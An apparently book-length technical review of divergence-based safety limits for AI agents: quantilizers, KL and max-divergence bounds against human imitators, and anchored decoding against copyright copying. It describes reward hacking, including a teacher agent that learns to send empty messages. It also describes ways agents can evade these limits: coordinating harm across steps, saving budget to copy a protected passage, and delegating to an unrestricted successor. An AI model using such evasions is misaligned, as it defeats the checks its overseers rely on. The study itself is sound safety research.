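The bound gets much worse when harm depends on a combination of actions. Each choice can multiply the probability of a combination by 1/q, so n choices can multiply it by (1/q)^n. Suppose a factory has six safety valves and an accident happens only if all six are closed. The reference closes each valve one time in ten, independently of the others, so it closes all six one time in a million. Closing a valve saves a little money, so a 0.1-quantilizer that decides about each valve separately always closes all of them.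 Each decision stays within a factor of ten of the reference, but the accident is a million times as likely. Each decision contributes ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, so the six add up to about 13.8 nats, which is the surprisal of a one-in-a-million event.

Taylor's example is a trading AI that buys or sells one share every minute, with a coin flip as the reference. Another computer records the trades as zeros and ones and, after a million of them, runs the record as a program. No trade is more than twice as likely as under the reference, so if the harms of individual trades added up, the AI would be at most twice as harmful as the coin flip. But the trades could spell out the code of a hostile AI. A quantilizer that ranks each trade only by its profit would not write that program, though an adversary that controls the ranking could, because at q = 0.5 it can choose every bit.

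The obvious fix is to quantilize the whole sequence of actions at once. This restores the factor of 1/q for every kind of harm but loses most of the benefit. Suppose a system plays 100 rounds, and in each it picks a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount. The reference picks uniformly and earns 50 in total on average.

| Method | Average total | Harm factor if harms add, at most | Harm factor for a combination, at most |
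|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1 in every round | 95 | 10 | 10^100 |
| q = 0.1 once, for the whole sequence | 55 | 1.3 | 10 |
| q = 0.977 in every round | 51 | 1.02 | 10 |

In the last row, the system discards only the worst 2.3% of the reference's choices in each round, so that the factors for 100 rounds multiply to ten. The system in the middle row does better because it can accept a bad number in one round in exchange for a good one in another. But its total advantage over the reference grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, as the extra votes did in the ballot example. Over 10,000 rounds it would earn about 1% more than the reference, compared with 10% over 100 rounds.

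This is why ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, as Taylor found. Quantilizing each round separately gives good results but an almost useless guarantee against coordinated harm. Quantilizing all the rounds at once keeps the guarantee but hardly improves on the reference. To get both good results and a useful guarantee, a designer has to assume something about how harms combine.

### One limit for a whole policy

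A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation. For tasks with many steps, Carey treats the choice of a policy as the single action to quantilize. In three simulated games, Carey ranked recordings of people's play by a flawed score and trained networks to imitate the top fraction. These quantilizers did better on the true score than agents trained to maximize the flawed one. They clearly beat plain imitation of all the recordings only in a game with a hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only game of the three where the theory offered a guarantee. The guarantee covers an exact draw from the top fraction, which a trained network can only approximate.

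*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an agent that avoids repeated draws in another way. The agent explores until it has seen every state of its environment, then picks a state at random from those with a high observed reward and stays there. If a robot's reward signal is wrong only in the shower and many other places also give a high reward, the robot will probably settle somewhere harmless. The average loss approaches zero as the share of corrupted states shrinks. However, few tasks consist of finding a good state and staying in it.

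Vanessa Kosoy developed a more general version in 2018 for Markov decision processes. In this standard model of step-by-step decisions, an agent moves between states, and the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Kosoy compares the share of time the system spends in each state s, Z(s), with the reference policy's share, Z₀(s), counting later steps for less.

An imaginary adversary assigns each state a penalty of zero or more. Its only constraint is that the reference policy's average penalty may not exceed 1. The system then looks for the policy with the best guaranteed value of average reward minus η times average penalty, where η sets how much the penalty matters. As Kosoy explains in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, the adversary can do its worst by putting the entire penalty on one state. It picks the state where the system's share of time is largest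 relative to the reference's. The guaranteed value is therefore

average reward − η × (largest value of Z(s)/Z₀(s)).

The logarithm of that largest ratio is the max-divergence between the two distributions over states. If the reference policy spends 1% of its time in a loading bay, the penalty there can be as high as 100. A policy that spends 5% of its time in the bay would then have an average penalty of 5. The penalty has no limit in states that the reference policy never enters, so the system has to avoid them completely.

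Kosoy calls the best policy under this rule "quantilal" and shows how to find it with a linear program, which maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the guaranteed value and the share of time the system spends on each action in each state. The shares can't be negative, must add up to 1, and must be consistent with how the environment moves from state to state. They are zero for states the reference never visits. For each remaining state, one constraint keeps the guaranteed value no higher than what the system would get if the whole penalty fell on that state. The computing time grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem, so finding a quantilal policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning.

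Comparing states also catches small differences that accumulate, which comparing actions can miss. A car that always steers slightly to the left of a human driver differs little from the driver at any moment, but it ends up off the road. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained systems on flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood-sugar control, and in chatbot training. In every environment, penalizing divergence between state distributions gave better results by the true reward than penalizing divergence between action probabilities. With the action penalty, it was hard in some environments to prevent exploitation of the flawed reward and still improve on the reference. They recommend chi-squared divergence, which is the average of the ratio P/Q under the system, minus 1. It penalizes large ratios more than KL divergence does, but unlike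 max-divergence, it isn't determined by the largest ratio alone.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports less encouraging results. It compares a safe policy, a policy that exploited a flawed reward, and a policy trained on the true reward in four small grid worlds. In many cases, no strength of penalty on state divergence ranked the policy trained on the true reward above the other two. A limit on unfamiliar states can't separate good ways of raising the score from bad ones if both lead to such states.

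### Penalties that add and adversaries that coordinate

Kosoy's adversary can only penalize individual states, and the penalties add up over time. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover harm from a combination of states unless the model includes that combination as a single state.

Suppose the ballot assistant's state records only the latest answer. A policy could toss a coin for the first voter and then repeat that answer to everyone else, much like the copies that shared a secret bit. Averaged over the coin toss, it spends half its time in the state "yes" and half in the state "no", as the reference does, so the max-divergence between the state distributions is zero.

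A small bias causes a similar problem. When harm adds up across answers, a quantilizer with q = 0.998 can raise it by at most 0.2%. But the same quantilizer can also raise the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to about 0.501, which is enough to win the vote nearly every time.

The designer can fix the model by adding information to the state. If the state includes a running count of the "yes" answers, a landslide becomes its own state. The reference almost never reaches that state, so the adversary can attach an enormous penalty to it. If the state contains the complete history, additivity no longer restricts the adversary, who can put the penalty for any combination on the final state.

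But the number of states grows quickly. A running count for a million answers needs about 500 billion states, and a complete record needs 2^1,000,000 for the last answer alone, a number with 301,030 digits. A polynomial-time algorithm doesn't help with a problem of that size. To keep the state small, the designer has to know in advance which combinations could be harmful, and the original cost bound was attractive because it didn't require that knowledge. The count also has to include answers from every copy of the system, since each copy's history covers only a few of the voters.

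The additive assumption is reasonable for cases like the needless warranties, where the harm from each sale doesn't depend on the other sales. It fails against an adversary that can coordinate, because the adversary can choose a goal that depends on how the outputs combine.

### Harmful actions in the reference

The reference distribution may contain harmful actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The choice is probably safe, even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple. Suppose there are 1,000 apples and the rotten one looks the most delicious. A 0.1-quantilizer picks it one time in 100, a 0.01-quantilizer one time in ten, and a 0.001-quantilizer every time. Lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. *Embedded Agency* also asks where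 a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected error.

The usual reply is that the guarantee limits harm relative to the reference. If the reference reproduces human behaviour, which is sometimes harmful, a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most ten times people's expected harm in a single choice. That is acceptable for tasks where people rarely do much damage. A clever system also can't make harm more likely by inventing a thousand variants of a harmful action, because the cut-off is based on reference probability, not the number of actions.

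The reply works only if people's hidden harms are small in absolute terms, and Taylor points out that they may not be. Ordinary actions can have large indirect effects, good and bad, that roughly cancel on average. A quantilizer might multiply the bad effects by ten without keeping the good ones. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, exactly imitating the reference is the only strategy with any guarantee.

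Repetition adds another difficulty because one action can remove the limit from all later ones. A quantilizer might hand its task to an unrestricted maximizer. MIRI answers that it will rarely do so if such delegation would be bizarre under the reference distribution. According to *Embedded Agency*, however, a quantilizer has no particular reason to keep its own decision rule when it improves itself or builds new agents. If the reference distribution is based on a programmer who starts automated tools every day, launching another agent may not be unusual.

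## Agents held close to an imitation of a trusted person

Quantilizers and KL limits both give guarantees relative to a reference distribution. If the trusted source is itself a model, as in anchored decoding, developers can read its probabilities directly. But nobody can list the probabilities of a trusted person's responses to every possible situation, so developers train a model to predict what people say or do and use that model's probabilities as the reference. Cohen and colleagues analyse an agent that has such an imitation as its reference and one KL limit for its whole lifetime. They find that the limit can fail even when the model predicts the person extremely well.

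### A limit for a whole lifetime

Cohen and colleagues, like Taylor, are concerned with badly specified goals, in their case the rewards in reinforcement learning. They worry most about capable agents that could take control of the process that assigns reward and so secure the maximum permanently. They argue that near-maximal reward is itself a sign of trouble in such agents, and that a safeguard should at least keep them from reaching it.

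KL regularization discourages extreme policies by making the agent maximize

expected reward − λ × KL(agent‖reference),

where λ is the price of each nat. A designer can also fix a maximum divergence and let the agent maximize reward within it. For language models, the best practices for this penalty depend on whether the reward comes from human feedback or from tasks with checkable answers, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 10*.

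Cohen and colleagues treat the agent's life as one long sequence of actions and observations that never restarts. Their limit covers all the agent's future actions and must hold whatever the agent observes. The observations cancel out of the log-ratio, as users' replies did earlier, and the chain rule leaves

lifetime KL = average over the agent's histories of Σ KL(agent's next action‖reference's next action).

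This is a pooled budget, so the agent can save its whole allowance for one opportunity.

### The person and the imitator

Training brings the imitator close to the person in one sense, by making KL(person‖imitator) small. The training data come from the person, so training penalizes the imitator for giving low probability to things the person does. The safeguard then keeps KL(agent‖imitator) small, and the designer hopes that KL(agent‖person) will be small too.

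Cohen and colleagues disprove this with a coin. The person always says "tails". The imitator says "heads" with probability ε/2, for some small ε, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. Then:

- KL(agent‖imitator) = 0.
- KL(person‖imitator) = −ln(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε.
- KL(agent‖person) is infinite, because the agent sometimes says "heads" and the person never does.

KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so two distributions can both be close to a third and still be far from each other, which is impossible with ordinary distances.

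The failure doesn't depend on an act being strictly impossible. Suppose the person would perform some act with probability one in a trillion, while the imitator gives it one in a thousand. KL(person‖imitator) is only about 0.001 nats. An agent that always performs the act is 6.9 nats from the imitator but 27.6 nats from the person. The missing 20.7 nats are the logarithm of the imitator's billionfold overestimate. In general,

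KL(agent‖person) = KL(agent‖imitator) + average of ln(imitator's probability/person's probability),

with the average taken over what the agent does. Training says little about that average, because it checks the imitator on what the person does. An agent that looks for overestimated acts can make it very large.

### A finite total error, in the wrong direction

Prediction theory partly supports the idea that a better imitator would solve the problem. A Bayesian imitator starts with a list of hypotheses about the person, each with a prior weight. It predicts the person's actions with a weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions, then shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predicted well.

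Let w be the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The imitator's probability for any sequence is a weighted sum, and one of its terms is w times the true probability. The other terms can't be negative, so

imitator(sequence) ≥ w × person(sequence), and therefore ln( person(sequence)/imitator(sequence) ) ≤ ln(1/w).

This holds for sequences of any length. Averaging over what the person does gives KL(person‖imitator) ≤ ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight on the truth, and the chain rule splits this divergence into a sum of errors over all steps. If w is one in a million, the errors add up to at most 13.8 nats, even over an infinite sequence. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that an infinite sum of positive numbers can be finite only if the numbers tend to zero. The predictions must therefore converge to the truth.

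The most general version is Solomonoff induction. Its hypotheses are all the computable ways of generating a sequence, and each program of n bits has a prior weight of 2^−n. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* recounts Solomonoff's original result, which bounds the total squared error by the Kolmogorov complexity of the true distribution (the length of the shortest program that produces it).

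All of this limits how far the imitator can underestimate what the person does, but not how far it can overestimate what the person would never do. Suppose the person never performs a certain act. The imitator gives half its prior weight to the hypothesis that the person never performs it. It spreads the other half over hypotheses in which the person first performs the act at step 2, step 3 and so on, with weight 1/(2t(t − 1)) for step t. After t − 1 steps without the act, the imitator's probability for it at step t is 1/t². The total error over an infinite sequence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is within the bound.

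By step 1,000, the imitator assigns the act a probability of one in a million. An agent that takes over at that step and performs the act diverges from the imitator by 13.8 nats and from the person by an infinite amount. After a million steps of data in which the act never appears, the divergence from the imitator is only 27.6 nats.

Real models only approximate a Bayesian mixture, which can weaken even the favourable bound. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study predictors that differ from the ideal mixture by a small KL divergence η. If the true hypothesis has prior weight w, the total error can grow by as much as η/w, up to a constant factor. For a prior weight of one in a million, a divergence of 0.001 bits raises the bound from 20 bits to about 1,600. Averaged over all the hypotheses, the extra error is only of order η, so a model can do well on average and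 still predict an unusual person badly.

### After an unprecedented event

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues is about an agent held close to a Solomonoff imitator. Whenever something simple happens for the first time, the agent can switch to a policy with nearly the highest possible utility while diverging only modestly from the imitator.

In symbols, let U be the agent's utility function, E an event that occurs for the first time after history h, and v any value below the best the agent could achieve. Then there is a policy worth more than v with

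KL(policy‖imitator) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × imitator(h)) bits.

K stands for Kolmogorov complexity. The last term is the length of the shortest program for one number, the target value times the imitator's probability for the history. A search for a good enough policy needs this number to know when to stop, and one can often choose v to make it simple. The constant d covers the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements. (The printed theorem divides the sum by log 2, which is looser than the proof requires.)

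For every program in the imitator's mixture, the proof builds an altered copy that behaves like the original until E happens and then follows the high-utility policy. The change adds a fixed number of bits, Δ, equal to the right-hand side above, so each copy has at least 2^−Δ times the prior weight of its original. Before E, the copy and its original make identical predictions, so data can't change their relative weight. When E happens, the altered copies together still hold at least a 2^−Δ share of the total weight. The imitator must therefore give every sequence of later actions at least 2^−Δ times its probability under the high-utility policy, so the log-ratio is at most Δ bits.

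Because this holds for each sequence separately, a limit on max-divergence from the imitator fails in the same way as a KL limit.

If the extra code takes 1,000 bits, the switch requires at most 693 nats in total, however long the agent keeps running. That averages at most 0.0007 nats per action over a million actions, and less than a millionth of a nat per action over a billion.

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data can make the altered copies less plausible only by raising K(E), which happens as simple events occur and stop being unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest unprecedented event in the last month of someone's life with the simplest one in their second month. They prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the step count, since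 reaching step T is always unprecedented. However long the sequence has run, some later step number has a very short description, such as 10^100.

An agent with a short life won't reach step 10^100, so the full result applies only to very long lives. But even a step number with no pattern needs only about ten more bits of description for each thousandfold increase in data, so the largest safe limit could rise by about seven nats.

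The danger in the theorem comes from a reward-seeking agent searching the imitator's unlikely behaviours for one that earns high reward, not from imitation itself. Someone who only samples from the imitator might see the high-utility policy with a probability as low as 2^−1000. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects several arguments that an advanced learner trained to imitate humans would threaten humanity with extinction.

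Cohen and colleagues call their use of Solomonoff induction, which can't be computed, the main limitation of their negative results. They regard it as an idealization of very careful, open-minded prediction, and point out that self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### A teacher that stops talking

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The reference was the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model, and the same model wrote the student's replies. After each student reply, a separate program rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received the rating as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

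A fixed penalty per token, as in ordinary language-model training, didn't work well because the reward outweighed it once the agent found a high-reward strategy. A penalty large enough to prevent this also kept the agent from learning. The researchers instead gave the agent a total of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. At each token, the network set what share of the remaining nats to use, and the software mixed the agent's probabilities with the base model's to match that share. The researchers raised the total gradually from zero during the first half of training.

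When allowed 20 nats of divergence from the base model, the teacher learned to send empty messages. These tended to get empty replies, which the rating program scored as neutral (0.5). The teacher used most of its nats on the first few silences. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so staying silent required hardly any further divergence. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it couldn't produce silence every time but used nearly all of its allowance trying.

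An agent kept within 10 nats of its reference can still reliably do what the reference does only once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model that imitates the people who wrote the training text, but was more than 10 nats from the people themselves.

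They then doubled the length of the conversations and kept the total divergence the same, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty messages were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. They advise developers to think about total divergence rather than divergence per token.

GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and rated the untuned model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of pairs, and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85%. It rated the 10-nat agent better than the 20-nat agent in 82%.

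The experiment supports part of the theory, because the agent used its nats early to move an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow. But silence would be simple under any reward, so the result doesn't confirm that reward-maximizing policies tend to be simple. The experiment was also small. The researchers did seven training runs and discarded one because the agent had learned too little.

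### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of imitator, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It ranks its hypotheses about the person by current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. For each action, it then uses the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis assigns.

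Suppose two hypotheses remain. Under one, the person says "yes" with probability 0.6, and under the other with probability 0.5. The imitator says "yes" with probability 0.5 and "no" with probability 0.4. With the remaining probability of 0.1, it asks the person to decide.

If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the truth, the true hypothesis stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The imitator's probability for any action is then never higher than the person's. Lowering the reference's probabilities can only increase the divergence from it, so

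KL(agent‖cautious imitator) ≥ KL(agent‖person).

Any limit relative to the cautious imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person. The imitator assigns probability zero to any action the person would never take, so no agent with a finite limit can take it. Cohen and colleagues sum up the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

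The agent may have no policy that stays close to the cautious imitator. When the hypotheses disagree completely, the imitator gives every action probability zero, and the agent has to stop and ask. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum of the cubed asking probabilities is finite over an unlimited lifetime, so requests become rarer, but they need not end. For example, an asking probability of 1/√t at step t satisfies this condition and produces about 2,000 requests in a million steps.

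The proven bound on that sum is also extremely loose. It is

(number of actions) × α^−3 × (24/w + 12).

With two actions, a prior weight of one in a million and a 1% risk of losing the true hypothesis, the bound comes to about 5 × 10^31. The cubes of a million probabilities can't add up to more than a million anyway, so the guarantee rules nothing out over any realistic lifetime.

The method did far better in a toy example. A travel agent chose restaurant features for three fussy clients, who would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million hypotheses. Over 32,768 steps, around 12,000 of which involved a client's request, it asked for help about 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

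Computation is the main obstacle to using this in practice. The imitator has to track the weights of an enormous set of hypotheses, and Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to approximate this for a language model. A small ensemble of models might be a start, but they hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, because it could leave out the hypothesis that matters. The guarantee also requires the true hypothesis to be in the set, and someone has to estimate its prior weight to choose α.

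### Total variation instead of KL

Limiting total variation distance instead wouldn't help, because it does little to stop rare acts that the trusted person would never perform. Cohen and colleagues also prove that, even when the reference matches the person's probabilities exactly, the best policy under this limit raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the flawed utility function.

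The proof is by contradiction. If the best policy raised the probability of a suboptimal action above its level in the reference, moving a little of that probability to an optimal action would increase the expected utility. The move would reduce the distance from the reference at the first action and increase it by no more than the same amount at the second, so the new policy would still be within the limit. The original policy therefore can't have been the best.

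### Replies and later work

In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do things they couldn't do themselves. Someone can sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if the steps toward it look nothing like what a person would do. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this and say they offer only a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". Another commenter compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, in which tiny changes fool an image classifier, and suggested applying the KL penalty to high-level summaries of the text as well as to its tokens.

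*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) puts the caution in the reward instead of the reference, by training a reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses. With an ordinary reward model, removing the KL penalty cut the tuned model's win rate from 40.2% to 7.2% and raised its divergence from 9.2 to 192.6. With the pessimistic reward model, training without the penalty gave better results than training with it. The method is practical today, but it does not bound how likely a rare disastrous act can become.

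Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, study an agent that compares its situation with earlier ones and asks a mentor for help when none is similar. It doesn't use Bayesian hypotheses. They prove that both the number of requests and the total shortfall in reward relative to the mentor grow more slowly than the number of steps, even when some mistakes are permanent. The proof assumes that experience carries over between similar situations. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation increases. With ten dimensions, the bound on the shortfall grows as the number of steps to the power 21/22, barely slower than the number of steps itself.

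*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the open-mindedness behind the theorem as a safeguard. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. Whenever something simple happens for the first time, the agent can't rule out that −L will follow forever. If L is 1,999, a 0.1% probability of that outcome is enough to lower the expected value to −1, at which point the agent hands control to a trusted mentor.

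If L is above roughly 2^K(E), the agent never triggers E before a mentor does. For an event that takes 100 bits to describe, L must exceed 10^30. The bound on the expected number of handovers to a mentor is proportional to L, so for such events it is far too large to be useful. The agent also can't be computed exactly, and it avoids harmless novelties as well as dangerous ones. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that it might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor who takes over later may be unable to stop that successor.

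## Anchored decoding: a limit per token that becomes a limit per response

Anchored decoding, which He and colleagues designed to stop language models from copying protected books, limits the KL divergence from a safer model at each token. The strength of the resulting guarantee for a whole response depends on how large the response's total limit is compared with the surprisal of the protected text.

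### Near access-freeness

To prove copyright infringement in the United States, a plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Two poets who independently write the same poem have not copied each other. Vyas and colleagues turned this idea into a condition on a model's probabilities. For each protected work, take a safe model whose training data did not include that work. A system is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work,

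divergence(system's responses‖safe model's responses) ≤ k.

The divergence can be KL divergence or max-divergence. In principle, a developer could get the safe models by retraining once for each work, leaving that work out each time.

The condition allows some copying. If a user pastes a chapter into the prompt and asks for it back, the safe model will repeat the chapter, so the system may do so too. Vyas and colleagues compare this to pasting text into a word processor. The system may also use facts and ideas from protected works, since copyright covers only their expression. A few bits of leaked expression are unlikely to infringe, because copyright requires a minimum amount of content.

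The protection therefore depends on how unlikely the safe model is to reproduce a work by accident. Vyas and colleagues expect the probability of this to shrink exponentially with the length of the text, which means the text's surprisal grows in proportion to its length.

### Combining two models

He and colleagues use one safe model, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, for all protected works. The other model, which they call risky, is larger and more capable, but its training data may include protected books. At each step, the software combines the two models' probabilities for the next token.

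Ideally, the software would find the distribution over whole responses that is closest to the risky model while staying within K nats of the safe one. That would mean searching through every possible response, so for each token the software instead looks for the distribution p that minimizes KL(p‖risky) while keeping KL(p‖safe) within the token's allowance.

If the risky model's own probabilities fit the allowance, the software uses them unchanged. Otherwise, the standard method of Lagrange multipliers gives a condition that every token must satisfy:

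ln(p/risky) + λ ln(p/safe) = constant,

where λ is the price of the constraint. Solving for p gives a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities,

p = safe^(1−θ) × risky^θ / Z, with θ = 1/(1 + λ),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At θ = 0 the result is the safe model, and at θ = 1 it is the risky model. The divergence from the safe model rises with θ, so a short numerical search finds the largest θ that the allowance permits.

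Suppose only two words could come next, and one of them continues a novel that the risky model has memorized. The safe model gives this word a probability of 1% and the risky model gives it 90%. An allowance of 0.5 nats lets the probability rise to about 22%, and 3 nats to about 77%. Using the risky model unchanged requires an allowance of 3.8 nats.

### Savings and an initial deduction

The two models agree closely on many tokens, which then use very little divergence. Anchored decoding saves the unused part for later. If k is the basic allowance per token, then

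allowance for token t = max(0, k × t − nats used so far − initial deduction).

Suppose k = 0.5, there is no deduction, and the first ten tokens use 0.1 nats each. The eleventh token can then use up to 5.5 − 1 = 4.5 nats, which is enough to give the memorized word its full 90%.

The deduction depends on the prompt. He and colleagues found that copying usually starts near the beginning of a response, and that prompts from protected books contain more tokens to which the risky model assigns a much higher probability than the safe model does. The software calculates the log-ratio between the two models for each token in the prompt, then deducts the average of the five largest positive values. With a deduction of 6 nats and k = 0.5, the first 12 tokens come from the safe model alone.

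The guarantee for the whole response follows from the formula. No token can use more than its allowance, so after t tokens the total can't exceed k × t minus the deduction, or zero if that is negative. A response of at most T tokens therefore uses at most kT nats. Since this holds for every possible response, the average total is also at most kT. By the chain rule, that average is the KL divergence of the whole response.

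Another version limits max-divergence instead of KL divergence. It sets each token's probability to the smaller of e^allowance times its safe probability and c times its risky probability, with c chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. In tests, this version offered a better trade-off between copying and fluency but a worse one for factual accuracy. He and colleagues mainly use KL divergence because they consider a worst-case limit too strict for copyright, where courts have judged the overall similarity of two works.

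### Results for six pairs of models

He et al. paired each of two safe models (1.8 and 7 billion parameters) with each of three risky ones (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout), making six pairs. They trained the smaller safe model to divide text into the same tokens as Llama 3.1. In the other five pairs, the two models divide text into different tokens, so the software combines their probabilities one byte at a time.

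The prompts came from 16 novels still under copyright. The researchers used six measures of overlap, such as the longest run of shared words, to see how much each system copied. They then calculated how much of the gap in copying between the risky and the safe model each method closed. Anchored decoding closed up to 75% of it while keeping fluency and factual accuracy close to the risky model's.

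Among methods at settings that closed at least 75% of the gap, anchored decoding produced the most fluent and accurate text for all six model pairs. With the small safe model and Llama 3.1 70B, 53% of the claims in its biographies were correct, compared with 44% for the best competing method and 9% for the safe model alone. With a limit of 1.5 nats per token, the same pair did about as well as Llama alone on question answering, summarization and programming.

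Running both models made this pair about 1.1 times slower than Llama alone. The byte-level version was 1.5 times slower, and its unoptimized calculation of the deduction delayed the first byte by more than three seconds. Without the deduction, it was 1.2 times slower and the delay almost disappeared.

The limit can also suppress harmless knowledge, because rare facts, like memorized sentences, are likely under the large model but not the small one. As the researchers raised the allowance, accuracy recovered quickly in biographies of frequently mentioned people but slowly in those of obscure ones.

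He and colleagues suggest using the method wherever a trusted reference should constrain a capable model. For that use, the guarantee matters more than the average amount of copying, because an adversary may behave differently from the models tested.

### When the budget exceeds the surprisal

Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, asks how much the guarantee rules out. Let S be the surprisal of a protected text under the safe model. Like the purchasing assistant that always recommends supplier D, a system that always produces this text has a KL divergence and a max-divergence that both equal the surprisal of its output, which here is S.

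If the budget K is at least S, this system is within the limit even though it copies the text every time. A budget of K nats therefore gives no protection against copying a text whose surprisal is at most K, and the threshold is the same for max-divergence as for KL. If K is smaller than S, no system within the limit can copy the text every time, because that requires S nats.

Vijayavallabh measured the surprisal of 758 passages, each 64 tokens long, from the same 16 novels under the small safe model. The median was about 3.2 nats per token. For a 50-token passage, with the novel's preceding text as the prompt, the median was 159.8 nats. An allowance of 3 nats per token, which Vijayavallabh treats as the original paper's setting, gives a 200-token response a budget of 600 nats. That is nearly four times the median for a 50-token passage and more than the surprisal of any of the 758 passages.

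| Length of passage | Median surprisal (nats) | Allowance per token at which a 200-token response's budget says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 32.0 | 0.16 |
| 50 tokens | 159.8 | 0.80 |
| 64 tokens | 204.8 | 1.02 |
| 100 tokens | 319.7 | 1.60 |

He et al. tested per-token allowances from 0.1 to 20 and describe 1.5 as representative of strong protection. That gives a response budget of 300 nats, which is still too large to guarantee anything about a typical 64-token passage.

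At 0.5 nats per token, a 200-token response has a budget of 100 nats, which is less than the 50-token passage's surprisal. But the two-bin inequality still allows the passage to appear with a probability of up to 0.63. A max-divergence limit of 100 nats would keep that probability below one in 10^25.

The saving formula gives a somewhat tighter bound for a passage at the very start of a response. At k = 3, the system can have used at most 150 nats by the fiftieth token, so the passage's probability is at most 94%. At k = 0.5, the limits are 25 nats and 16%. The advantage shrinks for later passages, because unused allowance may have built up by then.

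### Where copying began

The system copied much less than the guarantee allowed. Vijayavallabh paired each of nine safe models with a model that had memorized protected passages, then raised the allowance until near-verbatim copying reached 1% of the words. Copying reached that level at an allowance per token of 0.88 to 1.17 times the text's average surprisal per token. The guarantee had already stopped limiting copying of a 50-token passage at 0.08 to 0.17 times that average.

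It makes sense that copying started near the average surprisal, because a model that recites a memorized text from the first token uses up roughly the text's surprisal as it goes. An allowance well below that average runs out. The exact starting point is harder to explain. Two of Vijayavallabh's more detailed predictions failed, and changing how long one model trained on the passages moved its starting point from 0.88 to 1.35.

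In more than 100,000 runs with a budget, no response exceeded its limit, so the software's accounting was sound. But even a correctly enforced limit can be too large to rule out copying.

An adversarial model could exploit this by saving its allowance for a chosen passage. Suppose the allowance is 1 nat per token and the passage has a surprisal of 160 nats. If the model matches the safe model's probabilities on the prompt and on the first 110 tokens, it has no initial deduction and saves 110 nats. The next 50 tokens bring the total to 160 nats, which is enough to produce the passage with near certainty. Models that only recite memorized text don't save their allowance this way, so tests on them can make the limit look safer than it is.

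### Growing budgets and fixed budgets

Vijayavallabh also recorded how much divergence ordinary prompts use. The risky model here was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and responses had up to 200 tokens.

| Allowance per token (nats) | Budget for the response (nats) | Average use (nats) | Share of tokens on which the limit had any effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 9.3 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 78.5 | 59% |
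| 1 | 200 | 134.1 | 21% |
| 3 | 600 | 165.0 | 3% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 171.3 | 0.01% |

Running the risky model unchanged uses about 0.86 nats per token, so at the highest settings the system is the same as the risky model and leaves part of its budget unused.

A fixed allowance per token is also a problem because the total budget grows with the response, while the protected passage stays the same length. At 0.5 nats per token, a 200-token response has a budget of 100 nats, which leaves a weak guarantee for the 50-token passage. A 400-token response has a budget of 200 nats, which leaves no guarantee.

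The alternative is to fix the total, whatever the length of the response. The chain rule then limits how often the system can depart from the safe model. Let N be the number of tokens at which the divergence, given the earlier tokens, is more than ε. Each of these adds more than ε to the sum, and the average sum is at most K, so

average of N ≤ K/ε.

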